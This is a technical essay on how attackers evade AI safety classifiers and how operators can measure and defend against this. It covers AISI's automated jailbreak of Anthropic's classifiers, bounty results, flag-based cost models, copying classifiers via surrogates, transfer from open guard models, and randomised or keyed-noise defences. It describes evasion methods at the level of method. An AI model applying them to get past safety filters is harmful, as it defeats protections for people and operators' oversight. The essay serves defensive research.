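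They tested the attack on unseen questions about biological misuse and graded the answers on whether they contained specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score was zero. With it, the Claude model averaged 25.5%, or 68% with some basic follow-up prompting, and GPT-5 averaged 75.6%. These averages exclude empty responses. As with Westfeld's pictures, the number of queries means little without a measure of the quality of the result.

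Each query costs a twentieth of a cent or less, so the money is trivial. But this price is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty because it leaves out nearly everything else the attack required. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. Davies and colleagues also used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to stop the main model from refusing, and they worked from accounts that were exempt from bans. They acknowledge that on ordinary accounts the repeated flags would probably have ended the attempt.

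The attack also relies on the classifier always giving the same answer to the same input. Davies and colleagues did not try it on classifiers with highly random verdicts, and both companies have since developed countermeasures. So 660,000 queries is a fair estimate for an expert team attacking an unchanging classifier without interruption. An ordinary criminal would have needed much more time. A second expert team with the finished software might need much less, and someone who obtained the finished jailbreak would not need to search at all, since it works on questions it was not built for.

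The number of queries depended on the quality of the classifier. The same attack needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier that the team made by giving instructions to a small general-purpose model. That is less than a twentieth of what it needed against Anthropic's classifier. The tasks also differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the extra training helped.

Human testers had found evasions with fewer queries but far more labour. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and had over 300,000 chat exchanges. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. In an earlier two-month test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours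 attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

| | AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic's public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Queries or exchanges | About 660,000 | Over 300,000 |
| Payment | $330 for queries | $55,000 in prizes |
| Labour | Months of development, then automatic | About 3,700 hours |
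| Universal jailbreaks | One | One |
| Action against attackers | None | None |

The two attacks had different targets, so the table doesn't show whether people or software are more efficient. Query counts are also a poor measure of effort. The software sent about twice as many queries, but once written, it could send them without anyone operating it.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning real harm would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and patched the gaps those people found.

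Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four later designs in turn. They counted an evasion as serious if it answered more than five of the eight target questions, each in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The last column below is a 95% range calculated from their counts, assuming every query had the same small chance of success.

| System | Queries | Serious evasions | Queries per evasion | Plausible range |
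|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

The number of queries per evasion rises from each design to the next, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the production system were no harder to evade than the oldest one, a test of this size would still produce at most one evasion about one time in seven. The true uncertainty is larger because a few skilled testers account for the successes and their queries are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty between tests.

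The hours testers spent show a similar pattern. They found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody found any in 1,736 hours of work on the production system, although one tester reached a serious evasion in 30 hours. For the two-stage system, paid testers failed to find a universal jailbreak that answered every question in full detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme later did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Because a bounty's results depend on who takes part, an operator worried about well-resourced attackers should give more weight to what specialists achieve.

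AISI's figure also doesn't establish how strong the production system is. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of November 27, 2025, four days before Cunningham and colleagues began their trial of the production system on live traffic.

### Count flags as well as queries

All these figures treat one query like another. To someone probing a safety classifier they aren't alike. A query that the classifier allows costs him a fraction of a cent, while a query that it blocks leaves a flag on his account and may lead to a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed pricing the two separately:

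cost = *Q*total × *c*₀ + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged

Here *c*₀ is the base cost of any query, and *c*flagged is the extra cost of a flag, which is usually far higher. They then counted flags for the standard attacks on an image classifier. They treated the correct label as the one the attacker has to avoid, so every query that still received it counted as flagged. The table lists the attacks from fewest flags to most. Two of them limit how much any one pixel can change, and the others limit the total change to the image.

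| Attack | Share flagged | Flags (median) | Queries (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, per-pixel limit | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump, per-pixel limit | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |
| Boundary | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

In a label-only attack, the classifier's answer to a query is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. An attacker who uses queries efficiently will therefore have about half of them flagged.

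An attacker can trigger fewer flags by making more queries. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With plenty of eggs, the quickest method is to keep halving the range of floors, which breaks an egg on about half the drops. With one egg, the only reliable method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs and *N* floors, a good method is to go up √*N* floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors just skipped, starting from the lowest. This takes at most about 2√*N* drops. Finding a decision boundary along a line is the same puzzle, where each query is a drop and each flag is a broken egg.

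Applied to the watermark example, with 10,000 pixels, 1,024 possible distances for each, and every "yes" counted as a flag, the exchange looks like this:

| Search for each pixel | Total queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Keep halving the interval | 100,000 | About 50,000 |
| Jumps of 32, then single steps | Up to 640,000 | 20,000 |
| Single steps from the "no" side | Up to 10.2 million | 10,000 |

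Cutting the flags to a fifth takes up to a hundred times as many queries. There is a general limit behind these numbers. If an attacker sends *Q* queries to a classifier with fixed verdicts and can afford at most *F* flags, the number of different records he might end up with is at most (*eQ*/*F*)^*F*, where *e* ≈ 2.718. He therefore learns at most

*F* × log₂(*eQ*/*F*) bits

With no limit on flags, a million queries could give an attacker up to a million bits of information. With a limit of 50 flags, the same queries give him fewer than 800 bits. This is a strong argument for capping flags, which restricts what he can learn while inconveniencing ordinary customers far less than an equal cap on queries would. The cap has to cover all the accounts he controls, because 1,000 accounts with 50 flags each would give him 50,000 flags. It also doesn't help if he needs only a few bits or guesses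 well.

In practice, attackers have achieved only part of the possible reduction in flags. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to avoid flags and reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesign worked well for RayS, which drew less than half as many flags while making two to three times as many queries. It also worked on a commercial detector of sexual images, with 2.2 times fewer flags than the original attack. The redesign was less practical for HopSkipJump, which drew at most 45% fewer flags and sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, a trade they considered worthwhile only if a flag costs about 1,000 times as much as a query.

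That ratio is realistic for an AI service. Suppose the operator closes an account after ten flags and a replacement costs the attacker $5. Each flag then costs 50 cents, which is 1,000 times the twentieth of a cent that AISI paid per query. If half of AISI's 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers had been flagged, as in the image attacks, an attacker without an exemption would have spent $165,000 on 33,000 accounts. These prices are made up for illustration, but at most plausible prices the flags would cost far more than the $330 AISI paid for its queries.

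*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that Debenedetti and colleagues neglected the price of unflagged queries, even though their most cautious attacks send millions of them for every hundred flags. The objection is fair for image services that limit traffic, so an evaluation should report both flagged and unflagged queries, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend. For a language model at AISI's prices, though, a million unflagged queries cost about $500, which would not stop a determined attacker. Flags are also the signal an operator is most likely to notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on evasion, argues that even the few hundred flags left by the improved attacks are plenty to alert a defender.

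A low flag count doesn't prove that an attacker has learned little. The classifier doesn't flag evasions that work, so the count leaves out the most damaging queries. It also leaves out any searching the attacker does on a surrogate.

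## Estimate how well an attacker can copy the classifier

An attacker can use his queries to copy the classifier, by training a surrogate on its answers, instead of looking for a single evasion. He needs the queries only to train the copy, and can then try millions of inputs on it. These trials never reach the operator, so a query budget can't limit them and a metadetector can't detect them. Even if the real service returns only a verdict, the attacker can get scores from the copy, along with gradients, which tell him how much each small change to an input would raise or lower the copy's score.

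Based on figures in *HateBench* (2025), a study of hate-speech detectors, an attacker who wants to get more than about 17 texts past Google's Perspective uses fewer queries by copying it first. Attacking Perspective directly took 329 queries per text and succeeded 97% of the time, or about 340 queries per success. Building a copy took about 5,800 queries. Each text prepared on the copy then needed one query to Perspective and got through 47% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 660,000 queries to find one universal jailbreak, so even a copy that takes many queries to build could be worth building for that purpose, provided that jailbreaks found on the copy work on the original.

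The same trade-off exists in watermarking. Quiring and colleagues point out that estimating the secret pattern is harder than removing the mark from one image but does more damage, because someone who knows the pattern can also forge it onto images the owner never marked.

### A first estimate from learning theory

A simple filter might look at one number, such as the share of capital letters in a message, and block every message above a threshold. An attacker might want a copy that disagrees with the filter on at most 5% of messages. If he submits random messages, he needs about 20, because 20 random values leave gaps of about 5% between neighbours, and the threshold lies in one of those gaps. If he can choose the share of capitals in each message, he can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the threshold, so five queries are enough (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3).

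A filter that adds up *d* weighted features has about *d* numbers to find, so both figures grow by a factor of *d*. With 1,000 features and an error *ε* of 5%, ignoring constants, the attacker needs

random queries: *d*/*ε* = 1,000/0.05 = 20,000

chosen queries: *d* × log₂(1/*ε*) ≈ 1,000 × 4.3 = 4,300

The gap between random and chosen queries widens as the copy gets more accurate. Reaching an error of 0.5% takes 200,000 random queries but only about 7,600 chosen ones. The institute paid a twentieth of a cent per query, and at that price 200,000 queries cost only $100.

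*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) explains why the second formula matters for security. An attacker copying a model chooses which examples to have labelled, just as an active-learning algorithm does, so any active-learning method that can make up its own examples can also be used to copy models. The paper cites such a method for weighted sums that needs about twice as many queries as the formula gives, although it measures error as the distance between the copy's weights and the original's.

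The estimate depends on how the inputs are distributed. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) proves that choosing queries greatly reduces the number needed for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve and an even spread over any convex shape. Nobody knows whether requests to a language model are distributed this way, and there are several other reasons to expect a real classifier to depart from the estimate.

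An attacker can't always send the query he wants. The halving method calls for an input with particular feature values, and there may be no sentence that has them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise this problem for classifiers that first transform their inputs, where a query is useful only if some real input produces it. An attacker working with text may have to settle for the nearest sentence he can write, and the number of queries he needs may end up closer to the figure for random queries than to the figure for chosen ones.

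The boundary also isn't flat. A deep network has far more than 1,000 parameters, and recovering them exactly from verdicts alone is itself a research problem. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented the first method whose number of queries and computing time both grow only polynomially. A year later, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argued that this doesn't always hold, because some neurons are almost always active. The attacker has to see such a neuron switch off to recover its parameters, and this becomes exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. That difficulty helps protect the exact weights, but it is much less reassuring for a safety classifier, because the attacker needs only similar behaviour on the inputs he cares about.

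The attacker's starting point, by contrast, makes copying easier than the formulas suggest, and it probably matters most. The formulas assume that he knows nothing about the weights, but he can start with a language model that already represents the meaning of a sentence and train only a small addition to it. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) used this method to copy a hate-speech detector they had trained on about 160,000 labelled comments. The copy reached 85% accuracy after 1,000 queries, which would cost $10 at their assumed price of one cent per query. When the attacker's texts came from a different source than the detector's training data, a comparable copy would cost about $50.

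An operator therefore shouldn't use 4,300 or 20,000 as a safe limit. The formulas are more useful for showing that the number of queries an attacker needs depends on how complicated the boundary is relative to what he already knows, how accurate his copy has to be, and how freely he can choose his queries.

### Measuring a copy

Suppose a classifier blocks 1% of traffic. A copy that allows everything agrees with it 99% of the time but is useless. The table compares this copy with a hypothetical one that has learned something about what the classifier blocks, on 100,000 queries of which the classifier blocks 1,000.

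| | Always allows | Has learned something |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked queries that the copy also blocks | 0 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Allowed queries that the copy blocks | 0 of 99,000 | 1,900 of 99,000 |
| Agreement | 99% | 98% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.47 |

The useful copy has the lower agreement. The F1 score ranks the two copies correctly because it combines the share of the target's blocks that the copy finds (here 90%) with the share of the copy's blocks that the target also makes (32%), and ignores the many queries that both the target and the copy allow. But on a test set where the target blocks half the inputs, a copy that blocks everything scores 0.67, so an F1 of 0.8 there is less impressive than it sounds.

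The rarity of blocks also changes the learning-theory estimate. A copy with a 5% error rate on ordinary traffic is less accurate than one that allows everything, which is wrong only on the 1% of inputs that the classifier blocks. To reduce the error to 0.1%, a tenth of the block rate, the attacker would need about a million random queries from that traffic. He would do better to send a mixture in which about half the inputs are harmful, as the *HateBench* experiment did, but then roughly half of his queries would be flagged. With the experiment's 5,800 queries, he would have received nearly 3,000 flags.

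A defender should therefore measure agreement separately on harmful inputs and on borderline ones, such as a biology student's questions about viruses. She should also write new test inputs, because if the copy and the target have both learned the same public test set, they will agree on it even if the copy has learned nothing else about the target. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, an openly available guard model, classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 34% of novel ones. One possible reason is that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks.

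Fidelity, the copy's agreement with the target, is also different from accuracy, its agreement with the truth. One *HateBench* copy of Perspective agreed with Perspective on 95.5% of test texts and with human annotators on 84.1%. An attacker wants fidelity even to the target's mistakes, because he can use them to evade it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) adds that a fidelity figure means little without the number of queries used to achieve it. Studies of model copying often can't be compared on these measures. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) proposed the first general recommendations for evaluating these attacks, based on work with image classifiers.

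None of these scores measures whether evasions found on the copy work on the original, so the defender has to test that directly. In the *HateBench* experiment, that same copy disagreed with Perspective on fewer than 5% of ordinary test texts. But an attacker searching for evasions on the copy found a change that got 99% of his texts past the copy and only 47% past Perspective, so the two models disagreed on about half of the evasions. They disagreed more often here because the search looks for inputs the copy allows, and the copy is wrong about many of those.

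### Copies of commercial guardrails

In two studies from 2025, researchers built surrogates by querying commercial services. The table lists both studies alongside one by Wang and colleagues, who built and copied their own detector.

| | *HateBench* | Yao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI Moderation, Google Perspective | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen3 | Their own hate-speech detector |
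| Cost of the copy | About 5,800 queries | Under $85; 3,600 or 4,200 training examples | 1,000 queries |
| Quality of the copy | 93–96% agreement | 84–90% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
| Evasions that worked on the target | 25–49% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Defences tested | None | None | Four |

The *HateBench* agreement figures are meaningful because half of the test set was hate speech, so a copy that allowed everything would have scored around 50%. The attackers could see the detectors' scores, which makes copying easier than if they could see only the labels. Each transfer figure is based on about 120 texts and could be off by nine percentage points either way. Some of the altered texts had also stopped being hateful. When annotators checked a sample from the direct attack on Perspective, they judged 73% to be as hateful as the originals.

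*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, but that figure comes from a multiple-choice test about ethical values, and two models can agree about ethics while blocking different requests. The accuracy in the table compares the copies' judgements with the true labels, so it doesn't measure fidelity either. In the most direct comparison, on a set of jailbreak attempts, an automatic judge gave ChatGPT's answers a harm score of 0.025 and the copy's answers 0.201, eight times as high. The target was also a whole service, so its refusals combine the main model's own with those of any surrounding filters. The study shows that an attacker can roughly imitate a commercial service's refusals with a few thousand examples and less than $85, but not that anyone can use the imitation to get past the service.

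These targets all cover broad categories such as hate speech or general harm, which public models already detect well. A classifier for a narrow technical subject may take more queries to copy, because the attacker starts out knowing less about where its boundary lies.

Yao and colleagues suggest monitoring for suspicious queries, obscuring answers to them and changing the guardrail over time, but tested none of these. Wang and colleagues tested defences on a detector that returned scores. Shuffling some of the scores at random barely slowed the attacker. Pushing every answer towards whichever label was most common among the attacker's queries worked. The attacker's copy then gave nearly every text that label, and its F1 score fell almost to zero.

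That defence is meant to protect a model as its owner's property, and it works badly for a safety classifier. Most accounts send mostly harmless requests, so it would push answers towards "allow", and someone could weaken the filter by padding harmful requests with harmless ones. A simpler version shifts the boundary by a fixed amount for everyone. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker copying a weighted-sum classifier from its labels then learns the shifted boundary instead of the original. The owner of a valuable model can count that as a success, but a safety classifier uses the shifted boundary to decide what gets through, so the attacker still has the copy he needs.

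### Copying with the weights in hand

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) report what looks like much stronger evidence that an attacker can copy a classifier. They argue that training a language model to refuse harmful requests creates a kind of safety classifier inside it. To build an approximate copy, or surrogate, of that classifier, they kept only the model's first layers and trained a small classifier on top to predict whether the full model would refuse. The best surrogates had F1 scores above 80% with as little as 20% of the model. When the surrogate used half of Llama 2, attacks prepared on it succeeded against the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks aimed at the full model directly.

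These surrogates contain pieces of the target, so an attacker needs the target's weights to build them, and an attacker who has the weights isn't constrained by a query limit. The percentages are therefore almost no help in estimating how many queries it would take to copy a hosted classifier. They do matter to an operator who builds her classifier by lightly retraining an open-weight model. Attackers can download the original model, and if her retraining left the early layers mostly unchanged, they may already have a good part of the classifier.

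### Evasions that need no queries

An attacker can also skip the copying and search for an evasion using a public guard model. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard are all free to download, and the operator has no queries to count until the attacker sends the finished evasion.

How often this works depends on how closely related the two models are. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested language models trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read. An attack prepared on one such model succeeded 63.9% of the time against another with a similar base model and a similar defence. Attacks prepared on Mistral and Qwen models succeeded 0% of the time. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found almost no transfer between four guard models that check images as well as text. Its altered images fooled the model they were made for in 76–86%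 of cases but the other models in only 0.7–3.7%. Transfer was apparently low because each model processes images with a different component. This is weak evidence that evasions designed to transfer would also fail, because the attack made safe images look unsafe and its designers wanted low transfer.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Some harmful prompts work because of a quirk in one model, and these generally fail on other models. Others work because the training data doesn't cover them, and these tend to transfer because different models are trained on much the same data. Most well-known automated attacks find the first kind. The second kind is more dangerous to an operator, because it may get past both her classifier and the public ones.

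Shared training can create such common gaps. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. The researchers took 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits and trained them all further on one teacher's labels. Fewer distinct attacks could then fool 85% of the group, although attacks on each model separately succeeded about as often as before. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus showed the same tendency. An operator who labels her training data with a publicly available model may therefore give her classifier the same weaknesses as every other model trained that way. The finding also suggests why searching for attacks on a copy can work better than searching on an unrelated guard model,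 since the copy was trained on the target's labels.

Attackers often combine an open model with some queries to the target classifier. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that scores from an open guard model generally improved evasion of Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, but the attack still queried Prompt Shield. The surrogate-based attack by McKenzie and colleagues also queried its target.

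Limits on flags still help when evasions transfer poorly, because the real classifier flags each failed attempt. If 3.7% of prepared evasions work and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 27 attempts on average to succeed, and a ban after ten failures would stop about 69% of attackers. If 63.9% work, an attacker needs fewer than two attempts on average, and the same ban would stop almost nobody.

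A defender can find out which case she is in by preparing evasions on every open guard model she can get and sending each one to her own classifier once. The share that gets through shows the risk that no query limit can remove. She can then train surrogates on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of her classifier's answers to see how much that share rises. *HateBench* includes part of such a curve for TweetHate, an open detector. Evasions prepared on a surrogate worked 23% of the time when it had learned from 100 answers and 50% when it had learned from about 5,800. A cap of 100 queries would therefore still have left the attacker with nearly half of the success rate he got from the full set.

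## Randomise or replace the decision boundary

An attacker who searches for evasions, on the real classifier or on a copy, relies on the decision boundary staying the same. An operator can make verdicts near the boundary partly random, or change the classifier often enough that old evasions stop working. Watermarking researchers tried randomness about twenty years ago and found that attackers could overcome it by sending more queries. Randomness is also dangerous in a safety classifier because it sometimes lets a harmful request through.

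### Voting over random subsets

In 2005 Venkatesan and Jakubowski, in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, proposed a detector that never relies on the whole secret pattern at once. It works in four steps:

1. Pick a secret random subset of the positions that carry the mark.
2. Measure how well the image matches the pattern at those positions only.
3. Do the same for several hundred other subsets.
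4. Sort the results and compare the middle one, the median, with the threshold.

Venkatesan and Jakubowski designed their detector against an attacker who submits a nearly empty image. The attacker sets *k* of the image's wave-pattern coefficients to very large positive or negative values and tries all 2^*k* combinations of signs. An ordinary detector adds everything up, so a few huge values with the right signs are enough to produce a "yes", which reveals *k* signs of the secret pattern. When the detector also returned the strength of the match, Venkatesan and Jakubowski could start with two or three coefficients at a time.

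The median ignores a few extreme values. In their test, each of 500 subsets contained 1.25% of the marked positions. If the attacker has altered ten positions, the share of subsets that contain at least one of them is

1 − 0.9875^10 ≈ 12%

The other 88% of subsets still show no match, so the median stays near zero. In all ten test images, the average rose far enough to indicate a watermark, but the median did not. With 32 altered positions, about 33% of the subsets contain an altered position, and the medians reached the threshold. The attack fully succeeded only with 64 to 128 altered positions, which is consistent with the calculation that 56 are needed before more than half of the subsets contain one.

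Guessing 32 signs at once takes up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) queries. Venkatesan and Jakubowski suggested slowing the detector to a tenth of a second per answer, so that this many queries would take about 14 years. They also suggested drawing new subsets for every query, even from a hardware noise source, so that an attacker would gain little by comparing related queries.

### Repeated queries average the noise away

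The 14 years apply only to an attacker who guesses signs in bulk. An attacker can instead run the sensitivity attack. The detector's outputs near the boundary are now noisy, but the attacker can submit each image many times.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability, over the detector's random choices, that it flags image *x*. One answer gives little information about *p*(*x*), but the share of flags among *m* repeated queries is usually within about 1/(2√*m*) of it. Since *p* is a fixed function of the image, the images with *p*(*x*) = ½ form an ordinary fixed boundary. The attacker can therefore average repeated answers to turn the random detector into a deterministic one, which he already knows how to attack.

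El Choubassi and Moulin reported a successful attack on randomised detectors in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007). In *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), they gave a general procedure for reducing a randomised detector to an equivalent deterministic one. They concluded that the randomised detector inherits the deterministic detector's weaknesses, even when the number of possible random choices is exponentially large.

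The number of repeats depends on how noisy the answers are. Suppose noise flips 40% of the answers near the boundary, so each is right 60% of the time. If the attacker takes a majority vote over *m* repeats, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the chance that the majority is wrong to

exp(−2*m* × 0.1²) = exp(−0.02*m*)

This falls to 1% at about 230 repeats. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation gives about 130. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels. Its last column shows the most information one answer can carry.

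| Answers flipped near the boundary | Repeats that guarantee 99% confidence | Bits per answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 58 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 230 | 0.029 |
| 45% | 920 | 0.007 |
| 49% | 23,000 | 0.0003 |

If 40% of answers are wrong, learning the sign of each of 10,000 pixels with 230 repeats per pixel takes 2.3 million queries. That costs $1,150 at a twentieth of a cent per query, the price the UK AI Security Institute paid in its February 2026 attack. The attacker can instead ask once per pixel and accept that 40% of the signs are wrong, because the errors largely cancel when he subtracts the whole pattern. He then has to change the image by about six times the smallest possible amount, compared with 1.25 times if the signs are right.

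Noise near the boundary therefore multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by a constant. This can help when the query budget is tight, but the noise also gives honest users unreliable verdicts on borderline inputs. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, make the same two criticisms of earlier work that randomised verdicts near the boundary.

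Reshaping the boundary can be a better trade-off. In their work on detection games, El Choubassi and Moulin calculated the effect of a watermark owner deliberately using a detection formula that doesn't quite fit her images. In one example, this reduced by 6% the rate at which errors shrink as images get larger. For an image with 10,000 components, the bound on the error rate would rise about 60-fold and still be below one in 10^28. Each measurement also revealed only about an eighth as much about the pattern, so the attacker would need about eight times as many to reach the same accuracy. A watermark owner can accept the extra errors because her detector is more accurate than it needs to be. A safety classifier usually has no such margin, since harmful and harmless requests can lie close together.

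Attackers can average over secret keys as well. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested a text watermark whose provider picks one of several keys at random for each answer. Each key makes the model favour a different set of words. An attacker can send the same prompt many times and count which word comes next. The keys' effects cancel out in these counts, so the attacker can use them to write text with almost no watermark.

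| Keys | Attacker learns the watermark and forges it | Attacker removes the watermark by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 36% |
| More than 7 | Close to 0% | Over 97% |

With a single key, forgery succeeded 91% of the time. Adding keys protected the secret and made it easier to escape.

### Noise that repeats can't remove

Averaging works only if the noise changes from one query to the next. An operator can prevent that by computing the noise from the input itself with a secret key:

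noise = *F*(secret key, *x*)

*F* is a pseudorandom function. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, but the same input always produces the same output, so sending *x* 230 times returns the same answer each time.

Pang and colleagues tested adding keyed noise to the confidence score returned by a detector for watermarked text. Their attacker tried to make harmful text look as if it came from the provider's model by writing it one token at a time and keeping tokens that raised the score. Without noise, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, using about three queries per token. With noise, it succeeded 0% of the time, and the detector's accuracy on ordinary text fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

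The result is encouraging, but the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker could change several tokens at once to make the change in score stand out from the noise, though this would take many more queries. They also found keyed noise less effective against attackers who remove a watermark, because even nearly random word changes can remove it. Evading a safety classifier is closer to watermark removal, since the attacker wants a detector to miss something that is there.

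An attacker can also make changes that hardly move the classifier's underlying score, such as adding a comma. *F* returns new noise for each version, so 230 versions with different punctuation are almost as useful to him as 230 repeats. The operator can instead compute the noise from a simplified text, such as one without punctuation or capital letters, but the attacker can then swap synonyms. If the operator simplifies further, until all requests on one narrow subject share the same noise, some honest users will find the whole subject blocked however they rephrase their requests.

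Watermarking researchers proposed a similar idea, fractal boundaries, before keyed noise. The owner replaces the flat boundary with one that stays close to it but is jagged at every scale, like a coastline. Someone who measures its slope with tiny steps learns only about the nearest notch. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the boundary isn't random and the answer is always the same.

An attacker can get around the jaggedness by taking larger steps. Suppose the notches shift the detector's threshold by at most 5 in either direction, and a typical number in the secret pattern is 1. Brightening a pixel by one unit changes the sum by about 1, which the notches can hide. Brightening it by 100 units changes the sum by about 100, and the notches at the two ends of the measurement can distort that by at most 10. The test image looks worse, but the attacker only needs the measurement. Both fractal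 boundaries and keyed noise therefore protect mainly against attackers who have to move in small steps. Someone who probes a language model doesn't have to, because they can rewrite the whole request.

### A secret choice of features

A defender can also make one random choice, keep it secret and never change it. Chen and colleagues did this for a detector of edited photographs. They randomly selected some of 686 statistics about how neighbouring pixels differ and trained the detector on those alone. Their attacker knew the training data, the type of detector and all 686 statistics, but not which ones the detector used, and so prepared images against a detector that used them all.

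Those images always fooled the full detector. When the real detector used only 20 statistics, they fooled it 29% to 59% of the time, depending on the kind of edit and how far past the boundary the attacker had pushed them. The smaller detector still missed at most 1.3% of ordinary edited photographs. Preparing the attack against an average of 50 or 100 detectors with different random selections worked about as well as attacking the full one.

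The experiment assumed that the attacker can't query the detector. There are about 2^127 ways to choose 20 statistics out of 686, so an attacker can't guess the selection, but the detector's yes-or-no answers to 127 well-chosen queries could in principle identify it. The defence is therefore suited to stopping an attacker who prepares evasions elsewhere and submits only finished ones, a case that query limits don't address.

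A language-model classifier forms its own features during training, so its operator has no list of 686 statistics to choose from. Chen and colleagues note that such networks need other forms of randomisation. The operator can keep other choices secret, such as the training data, the base model, or which of the main model's internal activations the classifier reads. After reproducing the February 2026 attack, Anthropic found some early evidence that classifiers reading internal activations may resist it better than classifiers reading text. Davies and colleagues report this in an appendix, without figures.

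### Trying again until the classifier slips

Random verdicts help an attacker who doesn't want to learn anything. Suppose a harmful request has a 1% chance of passing each time, independently. The chance that at least one of *n* tries passes is

1 − 0.99^*n*

which is 10% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 99% for 459. A deterministic classifier that blocks the request would block it all 459 times.

A chance pass hardly matters in watermarking, because a copy that one media player wrongly reads as unmarked still has to pass the next one. It matters more with an AI safety classifier, because a misuser who gets through once keeps the answer.

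A little noise is enough to give a request that would otherwise be blocked a 1% chance of passing. If the noise follows a bell curve, a request that scores 2.3 standard deviations above the threshold passes 1% of the time. Clearly harmful requests score higher and pass less often, but the noise weakens the classifier for requests that score between them and the threshold.

The operator can avoid this by using noise that only lowers the threshold. She compares the score with *T* − *z* instead of *T*, where *z* is random but never negative. Everything that the fixed threshold would block stays blocked, and verdicts vary only in a band just below it. If 0.05% of harmless requests score above *T*, another 0.05% fall inside the band, and *z* is spread evenly over the band's width, she blocks about 0.075% of harmless requests. An attacker can still find both edges of the band by averaging verdicts,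 so the noise only delays him, but he can't get a request that the fixed threshold would block through by retrying it.

Keyed noise makes exact retries useless, but attackers can still reword their prompts. If 1% of rewordings pass, an attacker who tries 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, the same as without noise. Banning accounts after ten flags would cut that chance to about 10% per account.

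### One classifier at random, or both

According to Davies and colleagues, Anthropic also found in its follow-up work that randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may improve robustness, even though each is vulnerable on its own. The finding is preliminary and comes without numbers, but it is plausible because the February attack relied on consistent verdicts.

An alternative is to run both classifiers and allow a request only if it passes both. Suppose an attacker has an evasion that works against classifier A but not classifier B, and that each classifier alone blocks 0.05% of harmless requests.

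| Arrangement | Evasion passes on one try | Passes within five tries from one account | Harmless requests blocked | Classifiers run per allowed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice for each query | 50% | 97% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Random choice for each account | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 1 |
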